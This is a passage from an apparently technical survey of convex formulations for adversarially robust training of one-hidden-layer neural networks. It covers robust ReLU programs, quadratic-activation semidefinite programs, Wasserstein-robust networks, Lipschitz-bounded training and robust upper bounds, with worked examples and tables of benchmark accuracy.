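ReLU((X + Δ)vᵢ) = Dᵢ(X + Δ)vᵢ,

and likewise for wᵢ. The network and the convex model therefore make the same predictions under every allowed perturbation, which means that their largest losses are equal too. The recovery formula also preserves the weight penalty. So the convex objective at this point is exactly the network's worst-case training loss plus its penalty.

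If a network may have a neuron for each non-zero vector, the best such network is at least as good as this one. The optimal value of the convex program is therefore an upper bound on the lowest worst-case training objective such a network can reach.

For clean training the bound also holds in the other direction, because any network can be turned into a feasible point. In adversarial training, this isn't possible for a network with a neuron that switches on or off inside a perturbation box. Bai, Gautam and colleagues, in *Practical Convex Formulations of One-hidden-layer Neural Network Adversarial Training*, attribute the whole gap to excluding these networks, since the inner maximum is exact. By contrast, Wong and Kolter's training loss allows every network but overestimates the worst-case loss of most.

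Sampling the patterns does not weaken the guarantee. The proof treats each listed pattern separately and does not require the list to be complete. If a pattern is left out, the network has no neuron with that pattern. The sampled program may end with a higher loss than the full one, but that loss is still the exact worst-case loss for the network it produces.

Bai and colleagues sample patterns as in clean training. They also record the patterns that each random weight vector produces on copies of the data in which every coordinate is randomly moved up or down by ε. A pattern from these copies helps only if some other weight vector produces it on the clean data with the required margin.

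### What the constraints forbid

The previous section used the training points x₁ = 0.1 with label +1 and x₂ = −0.5 with label −1, with ε = 0.2. Without a bias, every neuron switches at 0, which lies inside the interval from −0.1 to 0.3 around x₁. The constraint at x₁ is 0.1|v| ≥ 0.2|v|, which only v = 0 satisfies, for neurons of either sign. The only feasible network therefore outputs zero everywhere and has a loss of 1 at both points. The network −(10/3)ReLU(−x) has an average worst-case loss of 0.67, which is the true optimum for small β. The robust program's value of 1 is a valid upper bound on this optimum, whereas the frozen-pattern value of 0.5 was too low. In any dimension, only the zero network is feasible if a single training point has all its coordinates smaller than ε in absolute value.

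A bias removes the difficulty here. The adversary cannot change the constant input that carries the bias, so the norm in the constraint should leave out the bias weight. A neuron ReLU(ax + b) must then satisfy |axₖ + b| ≥ 0.2|a| at both points, so it may switch at −0.2, which is 0.3 away from each. It may in fact switch anywhere from −0.3 to −0.1, the gap between the two intervals. The network

20ReLU(x + 0.2) − 1

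outputs at least 1 throughout the interval around x₁ and −1 throughout the interval around x₂, so its worst-case loss is zero. If we applied the original formula to a data matrix with a column of ones, the norm would include the bias weight. The bound would still be valid, but the neuron could switch only between −0.25 and −0.125.

On a line, a network needs to switch only in the gaps between boxes of different classes. In higher dimensions a neuron switches along a whole hyperplane, which must miss every box, even those far from the boundary between the classes. Suppose 16 points with label −1 lie 0.5 apart around the edge of the square −1 ≤ x₁, x₂ ≤ 1 (where x₁ and x₂ are now coordinates), one point with label +1 lies at the centre, and ε = 0.3. Neighbouring boxes on the edge overlap and form a closed ring. Any line that passes inside the ring cuts through one of its boxes, so every permitted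 neuron is either on at all 17 points or off at all of them. The network is then a linear function plus a constant over the whole dataset. Apart from the weight penalty, the lowest loss it can reach is 2/17, by answering −1 everywhere and misclassifying the centre. But the network

1 − 5[ReLU(x₁ − 0.3) + ReLU(−x₁ − 0.3) + ReLU(x₂ − 0.3) + ReLU(−x₂ − 0.3)]

outputs 1 throughout the central box and at most −1 throughout the ring. Its worst-case loss is zero, and even interval arithmetic certifies it at all 17 points. Adding more patterns to the convex program would not help, because the constraints exclude this network whatever the list contains.

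For the hinge loss, some of these constraints are enough to give a valid upper bound. As the previous section showed, a switch is dangerous only when the neuron's output weight and the point's label have opposite signs, so it is enough to constrain vᵢ at the points with label −1 and wᵢ at the points with label +1. The program stays convex, but its value may exceed the loss of the recovered network. In the ring example, all four neurons have negative output weights, so they only have to avoid the central box, which they do. With 20/3 in place of 5, the convex loss reaches zero. Bai and colleagues impose every constraint at every point, which keeps the convex loss exact.

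### Birds against ships

To test the method on images, Bai and colleagues trained networks to tell birds from ships in CIFAR-10. They used 600 images, each reduced to 147 numbers, and an ℓ∞ radius of 10 on the pixel scale from 0 to 255. With 36 sampled patterns, the convex programs produced networks with at most 72 hidden neurons, and the networks trained by gradient descent also had 72. The PGD attack took 40 steps of ε/30, starting from the clean image.

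The table shows accuracy on clean and attacked images. The first five rows are averages over seven runs, and the last two are baselines that train on a relaxed bound. One is Wong and Kolter's method, and the other is the gradient penalty of Raghunathan and colleagues, which comes from a semidefinite program.

| Training method | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Training objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, clean data | 79.56% | 47.09% | 45.60% | 0.315 |
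| Gradient descent, FGSM examples | 75.30% | 61.03% | 60.99% | 0.837 |
| Gradient descent, PGD examples | 76.56% | 62.48% | 62.44% | 0.822 |
| Convex, clean data | 81.01% | 0.49% | 0.36% | 0.007 |
| Convex, robust constraints | 78.36% | 66.95% | 66.81% | 0.651 |
| Linear relaxation | 74.05% | not given | 58.65% | not given |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 73.35% | not given | 40.45% | not given |

Convex training on clean data reached almost zero loss and the highest clean accuracy, but its networks misclassified nearly every attacked image. Solving the clean problem to global optimality evidently made the networks more fragile than training by gradient descent did. The robust constraints raised accuracy under PGD to 66.81 per cent and lowered clean accuracy by 2.65 points.

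Gradient descent on PGD examples stopped well short of the best network, reaching a training objective of 0.822 compared with 0.651 for the convex program. The 0.822 is computed on attacked images, so the true worst-case value may be higher. The 0.651 is the exact worst case for the convex program's network. The program reached this lower value even though it searches only among networks whose neurons do not switch inside the boxes.

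The guarantee covers only the training points. A neuron may switch inside the box around a test image, and the accuracies under attack are upper limits on the true robust accuracy on the test set. The attack was fairly weak, since it used no random starts. Networks with 72 hidden neurons are small enough for an exact verifier, which could have shown exactly how many test images were robust.

The comparison with the two relaxations has a similar limitation. Accuracy under PGD doesn't measure how loose a bound is, although Bai and colleagues take the results as evidence that relaxations can be extremely loose and unstable. A fairer test would also count the test images each method could certify. The semidefinite baseline was also at a disadvantage because its training failed when the penalty exceeded a small value.

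### Where the restriction costs more

A second experiment reversed the order of the training objectives. Bai, Gautam and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training*, trained on 581 records from a medical dataset on breast masses, each with five features. They standardised the features, set ε to 0.12, sampled 120 patterns and averaged the results over 20 runs.

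| Training method | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Training objective | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, clean data | 81.14% | 57.83% | 52.75% | 0.414 | 5 s |
| Gradient descent, PGD examples | 81.35% | 75.82% | 74.00% | 0.696 | 143 s |
| Convex, clean data | 79.80% | 43.41% | 31.14% | 0.243 | 37 s |
| Convex, robust constraints | 80.00% | 75.72% | 75.68% | 0.966 | 38 s |

A network that outputs zero everywhere has an objective of 1, so by this measure the robust program achieved very little. The boxes around 581 points in five dimensions probably leave few gaps in which a neuron can switch. The robust program is still as accurate as PGD training, because accuracy depends only on the sign of the score.

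Bai and colleagues attribute the slightly lower clean accuracy to overlapping boxes. If two points with different labels have overlapping boxes, no network can classify every point in both boxes correctly. In a one-dimensional test with 15 points and random labels, the convex program did not separate such points and assigned a single class to the whole neighbourhood.

In two dimensions, with 34 points and a radius of 0.08, there was enough room to separate the boxes, and the robust program separated all of them at three of the four strengths of weight decay that Bai and colleagues tried. At the same three strengths, the boundary from PGD training cut through one box. The strongest weight decay smoothed both boundaries. Bai and colleagues also compared the convex loss with the recovered network's loss around one training point, and the two were equal throughout the box, as the theorem requires.

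When the radius ε is very small, the term ε‖θₖ‖₁ mainly penalizes steep functions. On the medical data, training with a radius of 0.005 gave an average clean accuracy of 82.97 per cent, compared with 79.44 per cent for convex training on clean data.

### Size of the program

With the same patterns, the robust program has as many weights and constraints as the clean program. For 600 images, 147 coordinates and 36 patterns, that is 10,584 weights and 43,200 constraints. A solver also introduces a variable for the absolute value of each entry in an ℓ1 norm. The loss contains one such norm for every training point, which adds 88,200 variables. For the 11,809 digit images of 784 pixels in the previous section, it would add more than nine million. For ℓ2 perturbations, each norm becomes a second-order cone constraint instead, a type the clean program already needs for the lengths ‖vᵢ‖₂ and ‖wᵢ‖₂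 in the weight penalty.

On the medical data, making convex training robust added only about a second, and the training took roughly a quarter as long as PGD training. It is unclear how far this advantage extends, because the timings on the digit images, including those for the faster ADMM solver, cover only clean training.

Kuelbs and colleagues make the program easier to solve by replacing the margin constraints with a penalty, so that ordinary gradient methods can train it on a graphics card. They add

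ρ Σₖ Σᵢ max(0, ε(‖vᵢ‖ + ‖wᵢ‖) − sᵢₖxₖᵀ(vᵢ + wᵢ))

to the objective, where ‖·‖ is the dual norm and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. Starting from zero weights, they report negligible violations throughout training. But this penalty can be zero even when a constraint fails, because it adds the conditions on vᵢ and wᵢ together, and a large margin for one can hide a shortfall in the other.

Small violations can be accounted for without losing the guarantee. If sᵢₖxₖᵀvᵢ falls short of ε‖vᵢ‖, a perturbation can switch the neuron, but the neuron's true output differs from the frozen model's by at most the shortfall. Adding all the shortfalls at a training point to its hinge loss therefore restores a valid upper bound. This correction also covers the small violations left by a numerical solver. If the penalty treated vᵢ and wᵢ separately and ρ were at least 1/n, the penalised objective would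 itself be an upper bound on the worst-case training objective, without excluding any network.

### Sketches for other networks

Bai and colleagues outline an extension of the method to convolutional networks with two or three layers, which have similar convex training programs. A convolutional filter applies the same weights to many patches of an image, so its pattern must stay fixed for every patch of every training image. This probably restricts the filters more than the constraints restrict an ordinary neuron. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest response among the patches, needs one more set of constraints. The smallest response an adversary can cause at the winning patch must be at least as large as the largest it can cause at any other patch. The formulation perturbs each patch independently, although overlapping patches share pixels, so it guards against some perturbations that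 no adversary could produce. This keeps it sound but makes it more conservative.

For deeper networks, they suggest training one hidden layer at a time and stacking the results. A guarantee for the whole stack would require the uncertainty set for each new layer to contain every change that the earlier layers can pass on, and a small ball around the clean activations might not. They report no experiments on any of these extensions.

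Yin and Lesage-Landry instead train robust two-layer networks using the convex program with a sensitivity penalty mentioned in the previous section. On some regression datasets, their networks were both more accurate and more robust under attack than those from existing methods.

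## Convex adversarial training with other activations and uncertainty sets

Robust convex training of ReLU networks excludes every network with a neuron that switches on or off inside a perturbation box. Kuelbs and colleagues avoid this by replacing the ReLU with a quadratic function, which doesn't switch. Another approach keeps the ReLU and replaces the boxes around individual points with a ball around the whole data distribution. Both give convex programs that compute a worst case exactly. However, the exact worst case over one set can be a poor guide to the effect of perturbations outside it.

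### Quadratic neurons

Kuelbs and colleagues use the activation σ(t) = 0.09t² + 0.5t + 0.47, which stays within about 0.5 of the ReLU for t between −5 and 5. With incoming weights uⱼ of length 1 and output weights αⱼ, the network computes

f(x) = Σⱼ αⱼσ(uⱼᵀx) = 0.09xᵀQx + 0.5pᵀx + 0.47h,

where Q = Σⱼ αⱼuⱼuⱼᵀ, p = Σⱼ αⱼuⱼ and h = Σⱼ αⱼ. The same formula holds at every input, so there is no activation pattern for a perturbation to flip.

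The weights affect f only through Q, p and h. Bartan and Pilanci, in *Neural Spectrahedra and Semidefinite Lifts*, use this to make ordinary training convex. They collect the neurons with positive output weights in one matrix,

Z = Σⱼ αⱼ(uⱼ, 1)(uⱼ, 1)ᵀ,

and those with negative output weights in a second matrix Z′, with |αⱼ| in place of αⱼ. Then Q, p and h are the blocks of Z − Z′. Both matrices are positive semidefinite, and because each uⱼ has length 1, the last diagonal entry of each matrix equals the sum of the others.

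Any matrix Z with these two properties also corresponds to a set of neurons. To find them, we write Z as a sum of terms vvᵀ with v = (w, t), and call ‖w‖₂² − t² the excess of v. The excesses add up to zero, so if they are not all zero, one is positive and another is negative. Rotating these two vectors into each other leaves the sum of their terms unchanged, and at some angle one of the two excesses becomes zero. We repeat this until every excess is zero, and each v then gives a neuron with u = w/t and α = t². The semidefinite program is therefore exact, unlike the semidefinite relaxation of the ReLU, and 2(d + 1) neurons are always enough for d inputs.

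### The worst case of one quadratic

Near a training point, the margin is a quadratic function of the perturbation,

q(δ) = δᵀAδ + 2bᵀδ + c.

Suppose we need q(δ) ≥ γ whenever ‖δ‖₂ ≤ r. The function may be neither convex nor concave, but a theorem called the S-procedure still gives an exact test. The condition holds if and only if some λ ≥ 0 satisfies

q(δ) − γ ≥ λ(r² − ‖δ‖₂²) for every δ, inside the ball or outside it.

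If such a λ exists, the condition clearly holds, because the right-hand side is never negative inside the ball.

For the converse, let δ* be the worst perturbation, and suppose that it lies on the surface of the ball. The gradient of q there must be zero or point towards the centre, since otherwise a small move within the ball would lower q. So Aδ* + b = −λδ* for some λ ≥ 0. The function L(δ) = q(δ) + λ‖δ‖₂² then has zero gradient at δ*, which gives

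L(δ) − L(δ*) = (δ − δ*)ᵀ(A + λI)(δ − δ*).

If δ is also on the surface, the λ terms cancel and the left-hand side is q(δ) − q(δ*), which is at least zero. The lines from δ* to other surface points cover every direction except those tangent to the ball at δ*, and the tangent directions follow by continuity. So A + λI is positive semidefinite, and L(δ) ≥ L(δ*) for every δ. Since q(δ*) ≥ γ, this rearranges to the required inequality. If δ* lies inside the ball, λ = 0 works.

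A quadratic is non-negative everywhere exactly when its matrix of coefficients is positive semidefinite. The test therefore becomes

[A + λI, b; bᵀ, c − γ − λr²] ⪰ 0 and λ ≥ 0,

where the semicolon separates the rows of the matrix and "⪰ 0" means positive semidefinite. Every entry is linear in Q, p, h, γ and λ, so this is a convex constraint on the network.

For example, let the margin be 2.25 + 2δ₁ − 2δ₂² on the disc of radius 1. A gradient attack that starts at the clean input moves to (−1, 0), where the margin is 0.25, and stays there because the derivative in δ₂ is zero. With λ = 2 we can write the margin as

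−0.25 + 2(1 − ‖δ‖₂²) + 2(δ₁ + ½)².

Its minimum on the disc is −0.25, attained at (−½, √3/2). The S-procedure thus finds a harmful perturbation that the attack misses.

### What the quadratic program guarantees

For adversarial training, Kuelbs and colleagues give each training point its own γₖ, λₖ and matrix constraint, and minimise

(1/n) Σₖ max(0, 1 − γₖ) + β Σⱼ |αⱼ|.

The loss falls as γₖ rises, so the optimum uses the true worst margin wherever that margin is below 1. Kuelbs and colleagues prove that the program has the same optimal value as adversarial training of the original network if the network has enough neurons. The robust ReLU program gives only an upper bound.

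A quadratic network with a constant input for biases can separate the centre from the points around it in the ring example of the previous section, which no permitted ReLU network could do. It can represent 2 − 8‖x‖₂², which is at least 1.28 within 0.3 of the centre and at most −1.92 within 0.3 of any point of the ring. However, quadratic networks represent a much smaller class of functions. On a line, a quadratic changes sign at most twice, so a quadratic network can't separate four groups with alternating labels, however many neurons it has.

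The S-procedure also gives the exact ℓ2 distance from an input x to the decision boundary of a trained network. Its square is the largest s for which some λ ≥ 0 satisfies

‖x − z‖₂² + λy f(z) ≥ s for every z.

This is a small semidefinite program that gives a sound and complete certificate for ℓ2 perturbations. The same task is NP-hard for ReLU networks.

The proof of exactness requires a single quadratic constraint on δ, whereas an ℓ∞ ball needs one for each coordinate. Giving each constraint its own multiplier still produces a sound bound, but the bound may be loose, and minimising a general quadratic over a box is NP-hard. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* uses a similar link to polynomial optimisation to study how much robustness is lost by requiring efficient computation for linear and quadratic classifiers.

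### Trained on one ball, tested on another

Kuelbs and colleagues tested the quadratic network on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which has nine features per patient. They trained it against ℓ2 perturbations of length 1.5 but attacked it with FGSM in the ℓ∞ norm. The table gives test accuracy.

| ℓ∞ size of attack | Conventional training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.29% | 100% |
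| 4 | 94.29% | 94.28% |
| 4.5 | 86.43% | 92.14% |
| 5 | 75.00% | 91.43% |
| 5.5 | 62.86% | 89.29% |
| 6 | 56.43% | 85.00% |

Adversarial training helps substantially against the larger attacks, but its guarantee explains little of these results. FGSM changes each of the nine features by the full amount, so an attack of size 4 has ℓ2 length 12, eight times the training radius.

FGSM also seems to have missed many harmful perturbations. For the conventionally trained network, the average distance from a correctly classified example to the decision boundary was 1.94, so fewer than half of these examples can be 4 or more away from it. Any ℓ2 perturbation shorter than 4 also lies inside the ℓ∞ ball of radius 4. If the distances and the attacks refer to the same examples on the same scale, the network's true robust accuracy at that size is therefore below 50 per cent, far from the 94 per cent estimated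 with FGSM. The benefit of adversarial training also looks smaller when measured by exact distance, at least at a training radius of 1, where the average was 2.06 compared with 1.94 for conventional training.

Kuelbs and colleagues report no solve times. They argue that the convex programs need less computation than PGD training because they compute the worst case analytically. But they acknowledge that semidefinite programs limit the method for high-dimensional inputs. Each training point adds a matrix with d + 1 rows, which is 10 for the cancer data but 785 for an MNIST image. For inputs with a few hundred or thousand dimensions, they trained on small random samples of the data. The quadratic networks were still more robust under attack than networks trained by sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which seeks weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

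### Retraining the last layers of a larger network

For CIFAR-10, Kuelbs and colleagues returned to the robust ReLU program. They took a conventionally trained 18-layer residual network and retrained only its last two layers, using 500 sampled patterns and a multi-class version of the loss. The uncertainty set was an ℓ1 ball of radius 40 around the features that the earlier layers compute from each training image and pass to the last two. The table gives accuracy under FGSM attacks on the pixels.

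| ℓ∞ size of attack | Conventional training | SAM | Convex retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.69% | 92.77% | 92.90% |
| 1/255 | 61.32% | 73.21% | 81.60% |
| 2/255 | 40.36% | 52.06% | 67.09% |
| 4/255 | 25.21% | 27.60% | 49.90% |
| 8/255 | 17.33% | 13.14% | 36.03% |

Retraining two layers should take far less computation than training a whole network with SAM, and here it also gave better accuracy at every attack size. But it does not guarantee robustness to pixel changes, even on the training images. Such a guarantee would require a proof that no allowed change to an image moves its features by more than 40 in the ℓ1 norm, and the earlier layers had no robust training to limit that movement. FGSM is also a weak attack, so the 36.03 per cent at 8/255 is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Networks trained with interval bounds have much lower clean accuracy, but about 35 per cent of their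 answers are proved robust.

### A ball around the data distribution

Pallage and Lesage-Landry (2024), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Shallow Convex Neural Networks*, use an uncertainty set of probability distributions. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance probability mass must travel to turn one into the other. The Wasserstein ball of radius ε contains every distribution within ε of the empirical distribution, which gives each of the N training examples weight 1/N. An adversary can therefore move every example by ε, or move one example by Nε and leave the rest alone.

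For a linear model with absolute loss, the worst expected loss over this ball has a simple formula. Let z hold the features and the label of an example, and let θ hold the weights followed by −1, so that the loss is |θᵀz|. If the adversary moves z to z′, then

|θᵀz′| ≤ |θᵀz| + |θᵀ(z′ − z)| ≤ |θᵀz| + ‖θ‖_* ‖z′ − z‖,

where ‖·‖_* is the dual norm. The average movement is at most ε, so averaging over the data gives

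worst expected loss ≤ (1/N) Σₖ |θᵀzₖ| + ε‖θ‖_*.

The adversary attains this bound by moving every example by ε in the direction that raises its loss fastest. Training against the whole ball is therefore ordinary training with a norm penalty. The penalty is ε times the largest absolute entry of θ if distance is measured in the ℓ1 norm, and ε times the Euclidean length of θ if it is measured in the ℓ2 norm. An adversary who may move each example by at most ε leads to the same penalty, because moving fewer examples farther cannot raise the average loss more.

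### Which input changes the ball covers

A ReLU network is not linear in its input, so Pallage and Lesage-Landry apply this result after a change of variables. They sample vectors s₁, …, s_P, each of which defines a gate that is open at x when sᵢᵀx ≥ 0. They then form P blocks, where block i is x if gate i is open and zero otherwise. The lifted version of x contains two copies of these blocks, one for the vectors vᵢ and one for the wᵢ. The convex model is linear in this lifted vector, and the Wasserstein ball is defined in the lifted space, which has 2Pd + 1 dimensions including the label.

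This ball is a poor match for input perturbations. It contains many vectors that no perturbation can produce, because it allows the copies of x in different blocks to change in different ways. It also covers smaller input changes than its radius suggests. If k gates are open at x and a perturbation δ crosses no gate boundary, the lifted vector moves by √(2k)‖δ‖₂. With 100 gates, half of them open, this is 10‖δ‖₂, so a radius of ε covers such input changes only up to ε/10 on average.

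A perturbation that crosses a gate's boundary can move the lifted vector much further than it moves the input. For example, with s = (0, 1) and x = (1, 0.01), lowering the second coordinate of x by 0.02 closes the gate, and the two copies of x in the lifted vector become zero. The lifted vector moves by about 1.41, or 70 times the perturbation. The adversary's average budget may still cover such jumps if they happen at only a few training points, but a small ball excludes them if they happen at most points, however small the change to the input.

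The gates can also make the convex model and the ReLU network recovered from it give different outputs on new inputs, contrary to Pallage and Lesage-Landry's remark that the two agree there too under the usual conditions. For example, take the training inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), the gate s = (0, 1) and the neuron v = (0.5, 1). Both s and v are positive at the first point and negative at the second, so v satisfies the pattern constraints. At the new input (1, −0.1), the gate is closed and the convex model outputs 0, but the ReLU neuron outputs 0.4.

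### Outliers, buildings and stability

Pallage and Lesage-Landry designed the method mainly for corrupted training data, and their experiments contain no adversarial attacks. In one set of experiments, they sampled 2,000 points from each of four standard test functions, added noise and outliers, and measured error on clean test data. When 40 per cent of the training points were outliers and the validation data contained none, the Wasserstein network did about as well as a convex network with an ordinary weight penalty and a four-layer network trained by gradient descent, and it was the best on one function. When they also put outliers in the validation data, the Wasserstein network's error stayed low but was not always the lowest, and at the higher level of corruption even linear models were competitive.

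In the other main experiment, they predicted the hourly energy use of 16 buildings in Montréal, training on 12 weeks of data to predict the next week. The Wasserstein network had a lower mean absolute error than a Gaussian process, a common statistical model for such data, on ten of the 16 buildings. They also trained a version with the constraint that predicted consumption must not be negative. This reduced negative predictions on test data from 2,277 to 1,431 without a significant loss of accuracy. Some remained because the constraint applies only at the training points.

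The paper also proves a bound on the expected error on new data. With probability at least 1 − η, that error exceeds the average training error by at most

BR(2 + √(8 ln(2/η)))/√N,

where B bounds the dual norm of θ and R the norm of the lifted examples. For N = 1,200 and η = 0.05, the excess is about 0.21BR. Since BR is itself an upper limit on the error of any single prediction, the guarantee is weak. It also assumes that the new data come from the same distribution as the training data, so it does not cover an adversary who changes them.

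After training, Pallage and Lesage-Landry check stability in the input space with a separate mixed-integer program. It finds the largest change in output that a small perturbation can cause at any input in a given region. Binary variables represent the gates before and after the perturbation, so this check does allow gates to open and close. On building energy-efficiency data, the largest change reached the millions for weakly regularised networks. Jumps at gate boundaries may explain part of this, because they do not shrink with the perturbation. A larger Wasserstein radius made the networks more stable but usually less accurate. The check applies to the gated model, so a recovered ReLU network would need a separate check.

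### Limiting the slope everywhere

Yin and Lesage-Landry instead limit how fast the network's output can change anywhere in the input space. A number L is a Lipschitz bound if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖₂ for all inputs x and x′.

An ℓ2 perturbation of length ε then changes the output by at most Lε at both training and test inputs, even if it changes which neurons are active. For a regression model, the worst-case absolute error at any point is therefore at most the clean absolute error plus Lε.

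Computing the smallest such L is NP-hard, so Yin and Lesage-Landry use an existing semidefinite bound. Suppose the input changes by Δx, which changes the input of neuron j by Δaⱼ = uⱼᵀΔx and its output by Δzⱼ. The ReLU never decreases and its slope is at most 1, so Δzⱼ(Δaⱼ − Δzⱼ) ≥ 0. If for some multipliers λⱼ ≥ 0 the inequality

(Σⱼ αⱼΔzⱼ)² + 2 Σⱼ λⱼΔzⱼ(Δaⱼ − Δzⱼ) ≤ ρ‖Δx‖₂²

holds for all vectors Δx and Δz, then √ρ is a Lipschitz bound, because the second sum is never negative for a real network. As in the S-procedure, checking the inequality for all vectors amounts to checking that one matrix is positive semidefinite. With several neurons the test remains sound, but it may give a bound that is too large.

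For the two-neuron network g from earlier sections, the best bound is L = 2, which is exact. The clean margin is 2.5, so this bound certifies g at the origin for every ℓ2 radius below 1.25, the true limit. It does not certify the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1, although g is robust there. The corners of that ball are at ℓ2 distance √2 from the centre, so the bound on the change in g is 2√2 ≈ 2.83, which exceeds the margin.

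In training, the weights and multipliers are all unknown, and the inequality contains products of them. Yin and Lesage-Landry start from a trained network and fix its activation patterns, its output weights and the multipliers λⱼ. The squared error plus a penalty on ρ is then convex in the remaining weights. They alternate between solving this program and recomputing the best multipliers for the new weights, and the objective never rises. Fixing the patterns restricts the network only at the clean training points, and the bound L still accounts for every change of pattern.

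The table compares the method with an earlier non-convex one that minimises the same objective using ADMM. It gives the average reduction in the objective over ten runs, starting from 100-neuron networks trained by the earlier method. A negative number means the objective increased.

| Task | All 100 patterns | 50 of the 100 patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 7.46% | −10.32% |
| Servo | 5.92% | −27.18% |
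| Wine | 5.55% | −101.83% |
| Rastrigin (synthetic) | 3.89% | −109.45% |
| Solar | 3.74% | −3.95% |

The convex method had the lowest median error on clean data and under PGD attacks of size 0.1 and 0.2 in eight combinations of dataset and starting network. These included all three starting networks on the machine data, but only one on the servo data.

### Perturbations outside the set

More computation can shrink a relaxation gap, and constraints over the whole uncertainty set can prevent missed pattern changes, but neither helps when the perturbations that occur lie outside the set. The quadratic program computes the exact worst case for ℓ2 perturbations of length up to 1.5. It gives no guarantee against an attack of length 12, and a better solver would not change this because it would return the same network.

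A guarantee for one set of perturbations also holds for any subset of it. In d dimensions, the ℓ2 ball of radius ε√d contains the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, so a guarantee for the first covers the second. Guaranteeing robustness over the larger ball may be far too demanding in high dimensions. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 inputs, covering an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. Training must then also guard against perturbations outside the ℓ∞ ball, such as turning a black pixel white.

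The relaxations in earlier sections could bound how far the retrained residual network's features move, but on a conventionally trained network of this depth the bound would probably be far larger than 40.

How researchers choose the radius can also cause a mismatch. Kuelbs and colleagues suggest searching for a radius between the smallest and the average distance separating training examples of different classes, and report that robust accuracy rises with the radius up to a point. This is a reasonable way to tune a penalty, but it doesn't measure how far a real adversary can move an input. Even at the smallest radius in that range, the balls around the two closest examples of different classes overlap, so no classifier can be robust on both.

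## Upper bounds from robust optimisation without layer-by-layer relaxation

The S-procedure gives exact worst cases only for quadratic networks, and the Wasserstein penalty only for models that are linear in lifted features. Bertsimas and colleagues apply robust optimisation to ordinary ReLU networks of any depth. Their two training losses treat the network as one function of the perturbation, so they need no bounds l and u on the hidden neurons. The Approximate Robust Upper Bound (aRUB) takes little computation but can fall below the true worst-case loss. The Robust Upper Bound (RUB) is sound, but only for ℓ1 balls.

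### One worst case for each rival class

Both losses use the lemma from the first section, which bounds the worst-case loss using the worst margin for each rival class. Let dₖ = zₖ − z_y be the lead of class k over the correct class y, which is the negative of the margin. The lemma holds because no allowed δ can raise a lead above its maximum over the uncertainty set. It applies to the cross-entropy loss, log Σₖ exp(dₖ), and the hinge loss, but not to the squared error, which depends on more than the leads.

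The lemma is exact with two classes, because there is only one lead, but it can be loose with more. Suppose two rivals have leads δ and −δ, where δ lies between −1 and 1. The true worst-case cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e + 1/e) ≈ 1.41, but the lemma gives log(1 + 2e) ≈ 1.86 because it sets both leads to 1 at once.

### Linearising the leads

aRUB replaces each lead by its linear approximation at the clean input. By the dual-norm formula, the training loss for an ℓp ball of radius ρ becomes

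log Σₖ exp(dₖ(x) + ρ‖∇dₖ(x)‖q).

An older method linearises the loss itself, which gives loss(x) + ρ‖∇loss(x)‖q. Bertsimas and colleagues use this as a baseline and find it much less accurate than aRUB at small radii. When no neuron switches inside the ball, the leads are linear in δ, so aRUB computes their maxima exactly and is a true upper bound. The cross-entropy loss is convex in δ, so its tangent lies below it and the baseline underestimates the worst case. For example, if a single lead is 0 at the clean input and can rise to 2, the worst loss is log(1 + e²) ≈ 2.13. aRUB gives this value, while the baseline gives log 2 + 1 ≈ 1.69.

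When neurons do switch, aRUB can miss harmful perturbations. Suppose the input to the two-neuron network g from the first section can vary within an ℓ1 ball of radius 1 centred at (−0.5, 0). At the centre, both neurons receive −0.5 and are off, so g and its gradient are zero and aRUB estimates the maximum of g as 0. But at (0.5, 0), which is in the ball, both neurons output 0.5 and g is 1. If the margin were 0.5 − g(x), aRUB would give a worst-case margin of 0.5 when the true one is −0.5. Training on such an estimate can lower the loss by flattening the network at the data points while leaving it steep nearby.

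To test how often this happens, Bertsimas and colleagues compared aRUB with the loss under a PGD attack every 500 training steps, for all the networks they trained on 46 tabular datasets from the UCI repository. The table shows how often aRUB was larger.

| Norm | ρ = 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 94% | 99% | 95% | 86% | 81% | 79% |
| ℓ1 | 93.3% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% |

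At ρ = 0 both quantities equal the clean loss, so the shortfall there probably comes from ties or rounding. The ℓ1 figures are better because an ℓ1 ball is much smaller than an ℓ∞ ball of the same radius. All these percentages may overstate how often aRUB is a true upper bound, because it can exceed the attacked loss and still be below the worst-case loss.

The paper suggests that the slack in the lemma offsets the error of the linear approximation. This may be true when there are many classes, but not when there are only two, because the lemma then has no slack.

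### Splitting the network into convex and concave parts

RUB starts from an exact formula for the worst lead. Consider a network with one hidden layer, whose neurons have the inputs a = W¹(x + δ) + b¹. A rival's lead is rᵀReLU(a) + c, where r holds the differences between the two classes' output weights and c is the difference between their biases. Splitting r into its positive and negative parts gives

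lead = (r⁺)ᵀReLU(a) − (r⁻)ᵀReLU(a) + c.

The first term is convex in a and the second is concave. Fenchel conjugates express a convex function as a maximum of linear functions and a concave one as a minimum. The conjugate of f is f*(u) = maxₐ (ua − f(a)), and a closed convex f satisfies f(a) = maxᵤ (ua − f*(u)). For a ReLU the conjugate is 0 when u lies between 0 and 1 and infinite otherwise, so

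ReLU(a) = max of sa over 0 ≤ s ≤ 1, and −ReLU(a) = min of −ta over 0 ≤ t ≤ 1.

After this substitution the lead is linear in a, and therefore in δ. For each choice of s, we can swap the minimum over t with the maximum over δ, because the expression is linear in each of them and both range over convex sets. The dual-norm formula then removes δ:

worst lead = maxₛ minₜ [vᵀ(W¹x + b¹) + ρ‖(W¹)ᵀv‖q] + c,

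where v has the entries rⱼ⁺sⱼ − rⱼ⁻tⱼ. This formula is exact for every norm. It is also hard to compute, because the expression is convex in s and its maximum may lie at any of the 0/1 corners, of which there are 2ᵐ for m neurons.

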